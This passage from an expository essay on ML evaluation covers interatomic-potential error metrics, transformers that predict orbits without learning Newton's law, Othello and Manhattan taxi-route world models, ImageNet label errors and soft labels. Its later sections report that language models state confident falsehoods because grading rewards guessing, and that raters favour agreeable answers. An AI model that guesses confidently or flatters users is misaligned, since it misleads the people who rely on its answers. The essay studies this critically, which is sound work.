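An even larger NequIP network reached 97.9%, while the three MatPES networks in the comparison reached 91% to 93%. Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice of data. That is true of NequIP, but the choice of data made the larger difference for Allegro. Poor coverage, the original explanation for weak forces, also cannot be the whole cause, because the large NequIP network was trained only on atoms near rest and still predicted forces almost as strong as DFT's.

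Whether more data helps also depends on the task. Adding OMat24 greatly improved predictions of how well materials conduct heat, but hardly improved predictions of which new compounds are stable. Kavanagh and colleagues explain that OMat24 consists of distorted versions of materials already in the other datasets. A network can learn from distorted crystals how steeply the energy rises as atoms move out of place, which determines how heat travels through a material, but these crystals contain no new combinations of elements.

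Some individual processes remain difficult for neural networks. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that newer networks have much smaller force errors than earlier ones, but that even the best does not match DFT on the energy of a sulphur vacancy's jump through molybdenum disulphide.

### What an average force error leaves out

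Developers usually rank networks by average error in energy or force. Several studies from autumn 2026 show that this error can be a poor predictor of whether a simulation will work.

A low average can hide a few disastrous errors. Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *FP-DeErr*, call this dilution. They compared eleven networks on the structures in MatPES, which some of the networks had trained on. UMA, a network from Meta, predicted the strength of the force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, compared with 4.6% for M3GNet. But it was wrong by more than 5 eV/Å for 0.65% of atoms, the highest share of any network. In a simulation of 10,000 atoms, that rate would mean 65 such errors at every step, any one of which can ruin the simulation. UMA did not make these large errors on a sample from OMat24, which was part of its training data.

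Amirian and colleagues also tested whether networks could find the most stable material in a series. Each series mixes two compounds in different proportions, and each mixture can form several crystal structures. The table gives the results for five of the networks:

| Network | Average energy error (meV per atom) | Series in which it found the most stable material |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 49 | 23% |
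| GRACE | 52 | 45% |
| MACE | 53 | 41% |
| UMA | 83 | 36% |
| DPA4 | 84 | 45% |

M3GNet has the lowest average error in the table and the worst success rate, while DPA4 has the highest error and ties for the best. An error that is the same for every candidate does not change their order, however large it is. What matters is how much the error varies from one candidate to the next, and some of the competing structures differ by less than 10 meV per atom. (The percentages for all eleven networks are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were only 22 series, so small differences between networks mean little.)

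One must also choose whether to measure an error in absolute terms or as a share of the true force. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, squeezed and stretched thousands of simulated crystals by up to 10% in each direction. All eleven of their networks had larger force errors when a crystal was squeezed. At 10%, squeezing produced errors about twice as large as stretching did for crystals from the Materials Project, and more than three times as large for a set of crystals from experiments.

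But squeezing also makes the real forces much larger. For the Materials Project crystals, the errors were smaller under compression as a share of the real force. In the experimental set, the networks still did somewhat worse under compression when Du and colleagues compared squeezed and stretched crystals with equally strong forces. Relative error is the natural measure for estimating how hard a crystal pushes back. Finding a crystal's resting structure requires a small absolute error, because the search stops only when the forces fall below a fixed threshold, often 0.01 eV/Å or less.

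The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, start from the fact that a force changes an atom's energy only if it acts along the atom's motion. While a network drives a simulation, the total energy according to DFT drifts at a rate of

v₁ · ΔF₁ + v₂ · ΔF₂ + … + vₙ · ΔFₙ,

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i and ΔFᵢ is the error in the force on it. The dot means that only the part of the error along the motion counts. If an atom moves 1 Å, an error of 0.1 eV/Å along its path changes the energy by 0.1 eV, and an equally large error at right angles to the path changes it by nothing.

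Kang and colleagues tested this on 474 atoms at the boundary between lithium metal and a battery's electrolyte. They started two simulations from the same structure with the same kinetic energy, but with the atoms moving in different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond, the largest force error was 11.6% larger in one simulation than in the other, yet the errors had changed that simulation's energy by 36.1% less. They followed the atoms for only one femtosecond, which is enough to establish the principle but not to show how such errors add up over the millions of steps in a typical simulation.

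### Judging data that somebody else made

Bokulich and Parker's view that we should judge data by their fitness for a purpose seems to suit these cases well. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who generate them are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from software for studying communities of microbes, but the Materials Project's data are a good test of the objection too.

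The makers and users of this data had clearly different aims. The Materials Project needed calculations of resting structures and energies that were quick enough to run on a huge number of compounds. Kaplan and colleagues point out that accuracy across the rest of the energy landscape was not a priority, and Deng and colleagues note that such datasets were not originally generated for machine learning. The networks did not exist when the project began, so its staff could hardly have checked whether the data suited them.

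The check available to users was misleading. Developers normally hold back part of a dataset and test the finished network on it. When Kaplan and colleagues trained CHGNet on Materials Project data, its average force error was 0.070 eV/Å on held-back structures from the same source, but 0.265 eV/Å, nearly four times as large, on structures from MatPES. The held-back structures were as close to rest as those in the training data, so testing on them could not reveal what the training data lacked. Someone who downloads a finished network to simulate a battery may also never look at the training data.

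Wallis is therefore right that sometimes nobody is in a good position to make the judgement, but it does not follow that purpose is the wrong standard. Without a purpose in mind, it would be hard to say what is wrong with a collection of crystals near rest, since someone cataloguing stable structures needs exactly that. The lack of atoms far from rest is a defect only for tasks such as predicting how ions move, and Deng and colleagues discovered it by testing the networks on those tasks.

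If dataset makers record which functional and corrections they used for each structure, and how far the atoms were from equilibrium, users can more easily judge whether the data cover the conditions they care about. A network can use such records too, as PFP does with its labels.

Even a dataset made for training networks has this difficulty, because people use the networks for many purposes. MatPES was built for accurate forces and includes many structures whose atoms are away from rest. Yet in the test by Amirian and colleagues, the three networks trained on MatPES found the most stable material in only 14% to 23% of the series, compared with 41% for MACE, which had trained mainly on structures at or near rest. Anyone using a network to rank materials should first test it on similar materials whose order is already known.

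## Planetary orbits: networks that predict the path without the law of force

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can continue its path very accurately without knowing what makes it move. In 1687, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force,

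F = G × m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's physics also covers cannonballs, tides and flights to the Moon, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. It can predict the path of a new comet from its position and velocity at a single moment, whereas someone using only ellipses needs several past positions to fit one.

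A planet's path does not reveal how hard the Sun pulls on it. A pebble in Jupiter's place, moving at the same velocity, would follow almost the same ellipse, but the force on it would be far weaker. Similarly, Ptolemy's Earth-centred model gave accurate positions in the sky but the wrong distances to the Moon. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that it put the Moon twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. The Moon would then sometimes look twice as wide, which it never does.

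A neural network trained to predict how orbits continue could likewise learn either a shortcut that works only for that task or a law that also works for other tasks.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, to predict where planets would go next. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

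Transformers usually handle text as a sequence of separate symbols, and Vafa and colleagues treated positions in the same way. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next bin. Each bin was about 2 million km wide, and the bins extended from the star to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. In solar systems outside the training data, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets would stand still.

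Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalized from a few examples of a new task. Many rules can fit a few examples, so a network's answers to further cases depend on which rules it tends to learn, a tendency called its inductive bias. In Newton's physics, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies make up the state of a solar system, which determines everything that happens next. A network that had learned to describe orbits in these terms should make similar predictions for two solar systems in nearly the same state, whatever new quantity it has to predict.

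To check this, Vafa and colleagues invented 100 quantities that depended only on the state. For each one, they retrained a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples and looked at its answers for other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

#### Five formulas for gravity

A more direct test was to retrain the network to predict forces. When Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the forces on the planets in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Since the path hardly reveals a planet's mass, they included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Five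 samples of the predictions produced five formulas, in which m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The second is nearly constant for the simulated planets, which had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The formulas are evidence that the predictions followed no simple law. They don't show that the network stored five strange laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, however disorderly.

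Newton's law could be recovered from this kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also predicted each force by looking up the two known cases with the most similar states, and symbolic regression then found the correct law in all five samples. However, that method had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about both. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, correctly has the force weaken with distance but is still wrong.

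### Othello boards that allow the same moves

The same researchers found a clearer pattern in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them the board. More than 99% of the moves the networks then predicted were legal.

When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. A network can merge boards that allow the same moves and still predict legal moves just as well, but the merged description is not enough to work out who is winning.

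The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves, then retrained to identify which player had more discs, was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the earlier training. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar features of the board, and treats this as evidence that they represent it.

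### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows how a shortcut can fail in use. The researchers took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, calculated the shortest route for each, and wrote it as a list of compass directions. A transformer trained on these lists predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of its complete routes were the shortest possible. They trained another transformer on routes made of random turns.

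They then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows how many routes remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. Perfect routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random routes pass through the same streets in many different ways.

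Checking only the next turn can miss such weaknesses. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both, since the streets ahead are the same. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% out of a possible 100%, and the one trained on random routes scored 50%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random routes. They concluded that its picture of the city was incoherent, because the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and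 passed over other streets.

#### A good map and a lost driver

A network with a good map can also make route errors because it loses track of its position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. When they replaced the network's current position with an intersection next to the destination, it made the correct final turn on at least one ride for 99% of the intersections they could test. The network also encoded the streets between intersections. When they inserted the pattern for an intersection and then supplied a turn, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

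Thousands of these patterns overlap, so they interfere with one another when the signal for the current position is weak. The interference occurred mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the mapping test, a distribution shift. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal turns. Intersections with the same legal turns also had similar patterns, so the network could often confuse them and still make a legal move, much as the Othello networks could with boards.

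A passenger doesn't need to know whether the network has a bad map or loses its place, but an engineer fixing the network does, because one that loses its place may need longer training journeys rather than a better record of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues make a strong case against the original diagnosis for this network. But their detailed analysis of failures does not cover the network trained on shortest routes, which usually failed after a single detour.

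### Bins, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each symbol by a list of numbers that is random at first. Two neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, the best simple readout of a bin's position from its numbers accounted for only 86% of the variation in position (R² = 0.86). The force depends on distance, which a network can't work out without accurate positions.

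Using fewer bins makes their order easier to learn. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn their order equally well. But fewer bins also mean coarser positions. With 128 bins instead of 7,000, each bin in the solar system simulations would be nearly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

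Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, and some simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, bins were more accurate on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had chosen them.

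#### Two positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened its memory. Newton's laws explain why this might help. If Δt is the time between observations, then roughly

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path through the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate something very close to the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse.

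Liu and colleagues trained networks with memories of different lengths and measured how accurately a simple readout of their internal activity could recover each kind of quantity. The table gives R²:

| Positions in memory | Force | Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with intermediate memories fell in between. Networks with long memories also predicted the orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone who wanted only a table of future positions should therefore prefer the network that had learned Kepler's description.

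The short-memory network learned a simpler force law than Newton's. Every star in this experiment had the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses varied, and two positions would not have been enough to determine the force. A third position is needed to show how sharply the path bends, and so how strongly the star pulls. A readout also shows only that a quantity is present in the network. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the network used it, although Beckmann and colleagues did run such a test for taxi routes.

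### Did the retraining erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, offer another explanation for the senseless formulas. They repeated the orbit experiment and tried to predict forces in 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems. When they used a simple readout that left the network unchanged, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After they retrained the whole network on forces, the correlation was 0.05. Retraining had removed much of the information about speed and distance. Symbolic regression on the simple readout produced a formula with a 1/r² term, as in Newton's law, plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass.

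A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, and the readout was typically wrong by about a quarter of the true force. The original network therefore seems to have contained a rough version of the force but not an exact law, much like the long-memory networks of Liu and colleagues. Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to retraining data that covered only one mass of star, which did nothing to preserve the network's more general knowledge. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but it fits the five formulas less well because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after retraining on thousands of systems with different stars.

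Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the networks had predicted the next step badly, a simple readout of the gas's internal energy was wrong by 140% on average. Retraining a whole network reduced the error to 18%, because it learned the new task from the new examples. A scientist who wants to extract an unknown law from a network should therefore prefer the readout. Someone who plans to retrain the network for other tasks should test it by retraining, because they can't use a force that disappears in the process.

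### Which description did the network learn?

Low prediction error on one task does not show whether a network has learned a shortcut or an underlying law. In Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, the comparison is with people who can judge the flight of a ball without knowing any equations. Liu suggests training networks on more varied tasks. Ellipses fail for chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass, but Newton's law still holds, so a network trained on both kinds of motion would have more reason to learn it. (There are also theorems showing that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its surroundings work.)

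The training target also matters. Teoh and colleagues argue that training a transformer only to predict the next symbol does little to make it summarise the past, because it can look back at every earlier symbol. They add a second target, which is to predict the network's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. In theory, if a network met both targets perfectly, its current state would contain everything it needed to predict future symbols. They report gains over ordinary training in tests of this kind of knowledge. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a network to predict several turns at once made its treatment of Manhattan routes more consistent, and that a further target for its internal states helped it handle detours.

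Networks sometimes do learn physical laws without a training target designed to teach them. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video networks trained only to predict pixels learned to reproduce such laws to varying degrees.

The orbit networks were small and trained only on trajectories, so their failures don't show what a general model trained on physics textbooks can do. Vafa and colleagues also tested three such models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and 10 values of the force, and asked for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not identify these values as forces. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

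## Labels and answers: how detailed a correct answer has to be

The orbit networks had a clear training target because a simulation supplied every planet's position. For a photograph or a question about someone's life, people have to decide which answers count as correct and how detailed those answers must be. If graders demand more detail than a system can reliably give, the system scores best by guessing.

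### One label per photograph

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image-recognition networks. The standard version has 1,000 classes, and each photograph has one correct label. The classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so "dog" is not a possible answer, and mistaking a Sealyham terrier for another terrier counts as an error. If a cluttered photograph is labeled "computer mouse", the answer "desk" is also wrong, even if the desk is in plain view.

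ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether the class was present. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found three problems with this method. When a photograph showed several equally prominent objects, its label depended on which search had found it. People who saw one suggested label at a time accepted labels that were only roughly right, such as "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes were practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

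Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers use for testing. They collected possible labels from six networks and kept the original label wherever all the networks agreed with it. Five people judged the suggestions for each of the other 24,889 photographs. The researchers discarded photographs for which no label had enough support, which left 46,837 photographs with 57,553 labels in total. A network's answer now counted as correct if it matched any of the photograph's labels.

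About 29% of the relabelled photographs showed several objects or fitted duplicate classes. A network can reliably match the original labels of these photographs only by learning the tendencies of the people and search engines that produced them. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. A network that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels came with about 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from predicting the labelling procedure, much as weather networks learned the peculiarities of ERA5.

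Some labels were simply wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets with a program that flagged suspicious labels. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers supported the original label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet had 2,916 errors, or about 6%:

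| What most workers saw in the photograph | Number of ImageNet errors |
|---|---|
| The program's suggested label instead of the original | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

In about half of these cases, replacing one label with the other would not have solved the problem. Correcting the labels did not change how the networks ranked on ImageNet. But larger networks reproduced the systematic mistakes more often than smaller ones, so a modest increase in mislabelled photographs would have made a worse network look better.

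#### How hard to look

A more thorough effort found more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used seven trained annotators, who consulted the predictions of AI models. They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs need several labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. (Northcutt and colleagues had checked only the labels that their program flagged, so their 6% was a minimum.)

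At first, the annotators tried to label every object in each photograph. When they zoomed in, they found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surroundings. The list of objects depended on how closely each person looked, so Volkov and colleagues decided to label only what stands out when someone first sees the photograph.

On the new labels, networks trained specifically on labelled photographs gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while general models that handle both text and images gained 5% to 6%. The general models had probably learned less about the quirks of ImageNet's labels, so the old test had understated their accuracy more.

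One label per photograph is enough when the photograph clearly shows one object that fits only one class. It can also be enough for comparing two networks whose scores are far apart, even if some labels are wrong. It is a poor basis for choosing between networks whose scores differ by half a point, or for training a system to list everything in a room.

### Keeping the disagreement

Careful annotators can disagree about the same item. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which give one answer per item, usually by majority vote, from soft labels, which can record how the votes split.

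Suppose 30% of readers would call a certain comment sexist. A majority vote among three randomly chosen readers would label it sexist about 22% of the time, and a vote among eleven only about 8% of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority label more consistent but less likely to reflect the minority's view. The majority label is enough for a moderator who removes only comments that most readers find sexist, but a moderator who wants to review anything that a quarter of readers find sexist needs to know what share of readers do.

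*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their votes is a much better training target than any single vote. Results so far are mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested this on enthymemes, arguments that leave something unstated. The same kind of network found 61% of the implicit ones when trained on majority labels and 71% when trained on soft labels, which keep the spread of votes. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and majority voting tended to label them as containing no enthymeme. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. For sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that keeping the disagreement had more effect on which comments were predicted correctly than on how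 well the predictions matched the annotators overall.

Annotators also have to disagree often enough for recording their disagreement to be useful. In the sarcasm dataset *Yor-Sarc* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 83.9% of the items, and a hard label for those items loses no information about their judgments.

The cause of the disagreement matters too. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) trained networks on single labels and selected galaxies by how strongly people agreed about them, partly because this was simpler. A galaxy's shape doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a vote can remove some careless mistakes. But a network trained only on galaxies that people agree about may do badly when astronomers use it on the difficult ones that were left out.

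### The date or just the year

Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961, so it is also true that he was born in 1961. Tests of language models usually compare each answer with reference answers at only one level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a test that accepts several levels. They took 12,452 questions with known answers, looked up descriptions of the relevant people, places and works in Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write less detailed versions of each answer. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the test accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England.

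An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate score for informativeness gives the *i*-th level a weight of

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

so the most detailed answer earns 1, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls for coarser ones.

Accepting coarser answers raised the measured accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave a detailed answer whether or not they knew it. ChatGPT did the same in 2023. When researchers repeatedly asked it when a professor called Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, and only the year was right.

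Yona and colleagues therefore tried sampling several answers and having a model state what the answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The usual tests also underestimated the models' knowledge of obscure people. Accuracy on exact answers fell steeply for less famous names, but when answers at any level of detail were accepted, accuracy hardly fell beyond a certain level of obscurity.

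Coarse answers are easier to guess, though. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model could answer "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian. Some accepted answers are also nearly useless. For the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine*, "a playwright" counts as correct, as does "Elmer Rice".

#### How much is a year worth?

For dates, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base the credit on how far an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

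credit = log(1,000 years / length of the period given) / log(1,000 years / 1 day).

A correct answer scores 1 for an exact date, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is.

This formula prevents a model from scoring well by giving vague answers. The smallest of the four models got 14% of birth and death dates right. Reducing each of its answers to a century raised that to 87%, but the average credit was only 0.03. Reducing dates to years was more useful for Ministral 3 3B, a somewhat larger model, and raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%.

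Ellinger and Groh also trained the models to choose the level of detail themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used the most detailed value that at least 16 of them supported as the training target. If the answers were usable but had no such value in common, the target was "I don't know". Ministral's average credit for dates rose from −0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.15 for reducing every date to a year. For the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, training raised the credit only to 0.16, while reducing every date to a year gave 0.30. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the trained Gemma often gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained. Because the training target depends only on agreement among the sampled answers, a model that consistently repeats a false date will learn to state it.

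*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes a related method for longer texts, which replaces each uncertain claim with a vaguer one instead of deleting it. The paper reports that in tests on five models, this method balanced reliability and detail better than seven alternatives.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a person's exact date of birth and 90% to the year. If only the exact date scores, giving the date earns 0.4 points on average and giving only the year earns nothing, so the model should give the date. If a correct year earns credit c, giving the year earns 0.9c on average, which is more than 0.4 when c is above about 0.44 (0.4/0.9). Ellinger and Groh's 0.54 is above that threshold.

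This assumes that a wrong date earns nothing. A grader might instead give credit c to a wrong date that contains the right year, which seems fair. Guessing the full date would then earn 0.4 + 0.5c on average, which is more than the 0.9c for giving only the year whenever c is below 1. The model should then add a day and month however unsure it is of them. Partial credit for the year therefore encourages a model to leave out details it is unsure of only if getting those details wrong forfeits the credit.

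Penalties for wrong answers change the calculation again. The table shows the average score for each choice:

| Grading rule | Exact date | Year only | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact date scores | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct year earns 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Only the exact date scores, anything else costs 1 | −0.20 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct year earns 0.54, wrong answers cost 1 | −0.20 | 0.39 | 0 |

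Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models state falsehoods so confidently partly because of scoring rules that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Under such rules, guessing can never lower the expected score. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Such tests favour a reply like "September 30" over "Sometime in autumn", even when the model is sure only of the season.

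Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50% and 9 points when t is 90%. As the table's third row shows, a model that follows this rule will say "I don't know" even though it is 90% sure of the year. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling their choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but consider it better than having no third option.

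They tested the proposal in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models from 2025 answered each question twice and withheld their answer if the two replies were inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would have discouraged it. But with a penalty of one point per mistake, withholding inconsistent answers raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the instructions included the penalty, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. When the instructions said there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two replies instead of withholding its answer, and its accuracy rose slightly. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check for consistency, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

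#### Is grading really the cause?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the idea was not new, but that the claim that different training and tests could fix the problem was. The evidence for that claim is still indirect, because the experiment shows that fairer tests would favour a cautious model but did not involve training a model for those tests. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

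*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two explanations for hallucination besides grading. The first is a mathematical argument that no language model can be right about every possible input. The second is that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* responds to the first that a model can always decline to answer. The second is harder to dismiss, because changing the tests would not change what people like. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* reports that the first version of ChatGPT was noticeably cautious, and that users soon wanted more authoritative answers.

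Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how certain an answer needs to be. Someone who asks for a birthday might be filling in a legal form or settling a bet, and a model usually has to infer which.

### Electrons that orbit like planets

"Born in 1961" is less detailed than a full birth date but still true. But simplified explanations are often false. For example, many people first learn that electrons orbit the nucleus of an atom as planets orbit the Sun. According to quantum mechanics, an electron in an atom has no definite path, only a probability of being found in each place.

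The planetary picture still gives some right answers. In 1913, the physicist Niels Bohr added a rule that allows only certain orbits. In hydrogen, the *n*-th orbit has an energy of −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, so an electron that drops from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts. That corresponds to red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which hydrogen really does emit. The table shows how the picture does on other questions:

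| Question | Answer from the planetary picture | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is most of an atom's mass? | In the nucleus | Yes |
| What keeps the electrons near the nucleus? | An attraction that weakens with the square of the distance | Yes |
| What colour is the light described above? | Red, if we add Bohr's rule | Yes |
| What shape is a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state? | A flat disc | No, it is a sphere |
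| How long does a hydrogen atom last? | About 16 trillionths of a second without Bohr's rule, because a circling charge radiates away its energy | No |

The picture helps a ten-year-old who needs to know what an atom contains and what holds it together. It misleads a chemistry student who uses it to work out why water molecules are bent, because their shape depends on how the electrons are spread out in space. It is also more likely to mislead anyone who hasn't been told it is only a picture, since they can't know which features to trust.

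A teacher can often avoid the false picture of electrons orbiting the nucleus like planets by saying that electrons are attracted to the nucleus and stay in the region around it. This is true, short and easy to understand. The planetary picture is worth using when it adds something, such as a memorable image or a way to calculate the colours of light that hydrogen emits.

#### What a grader should do

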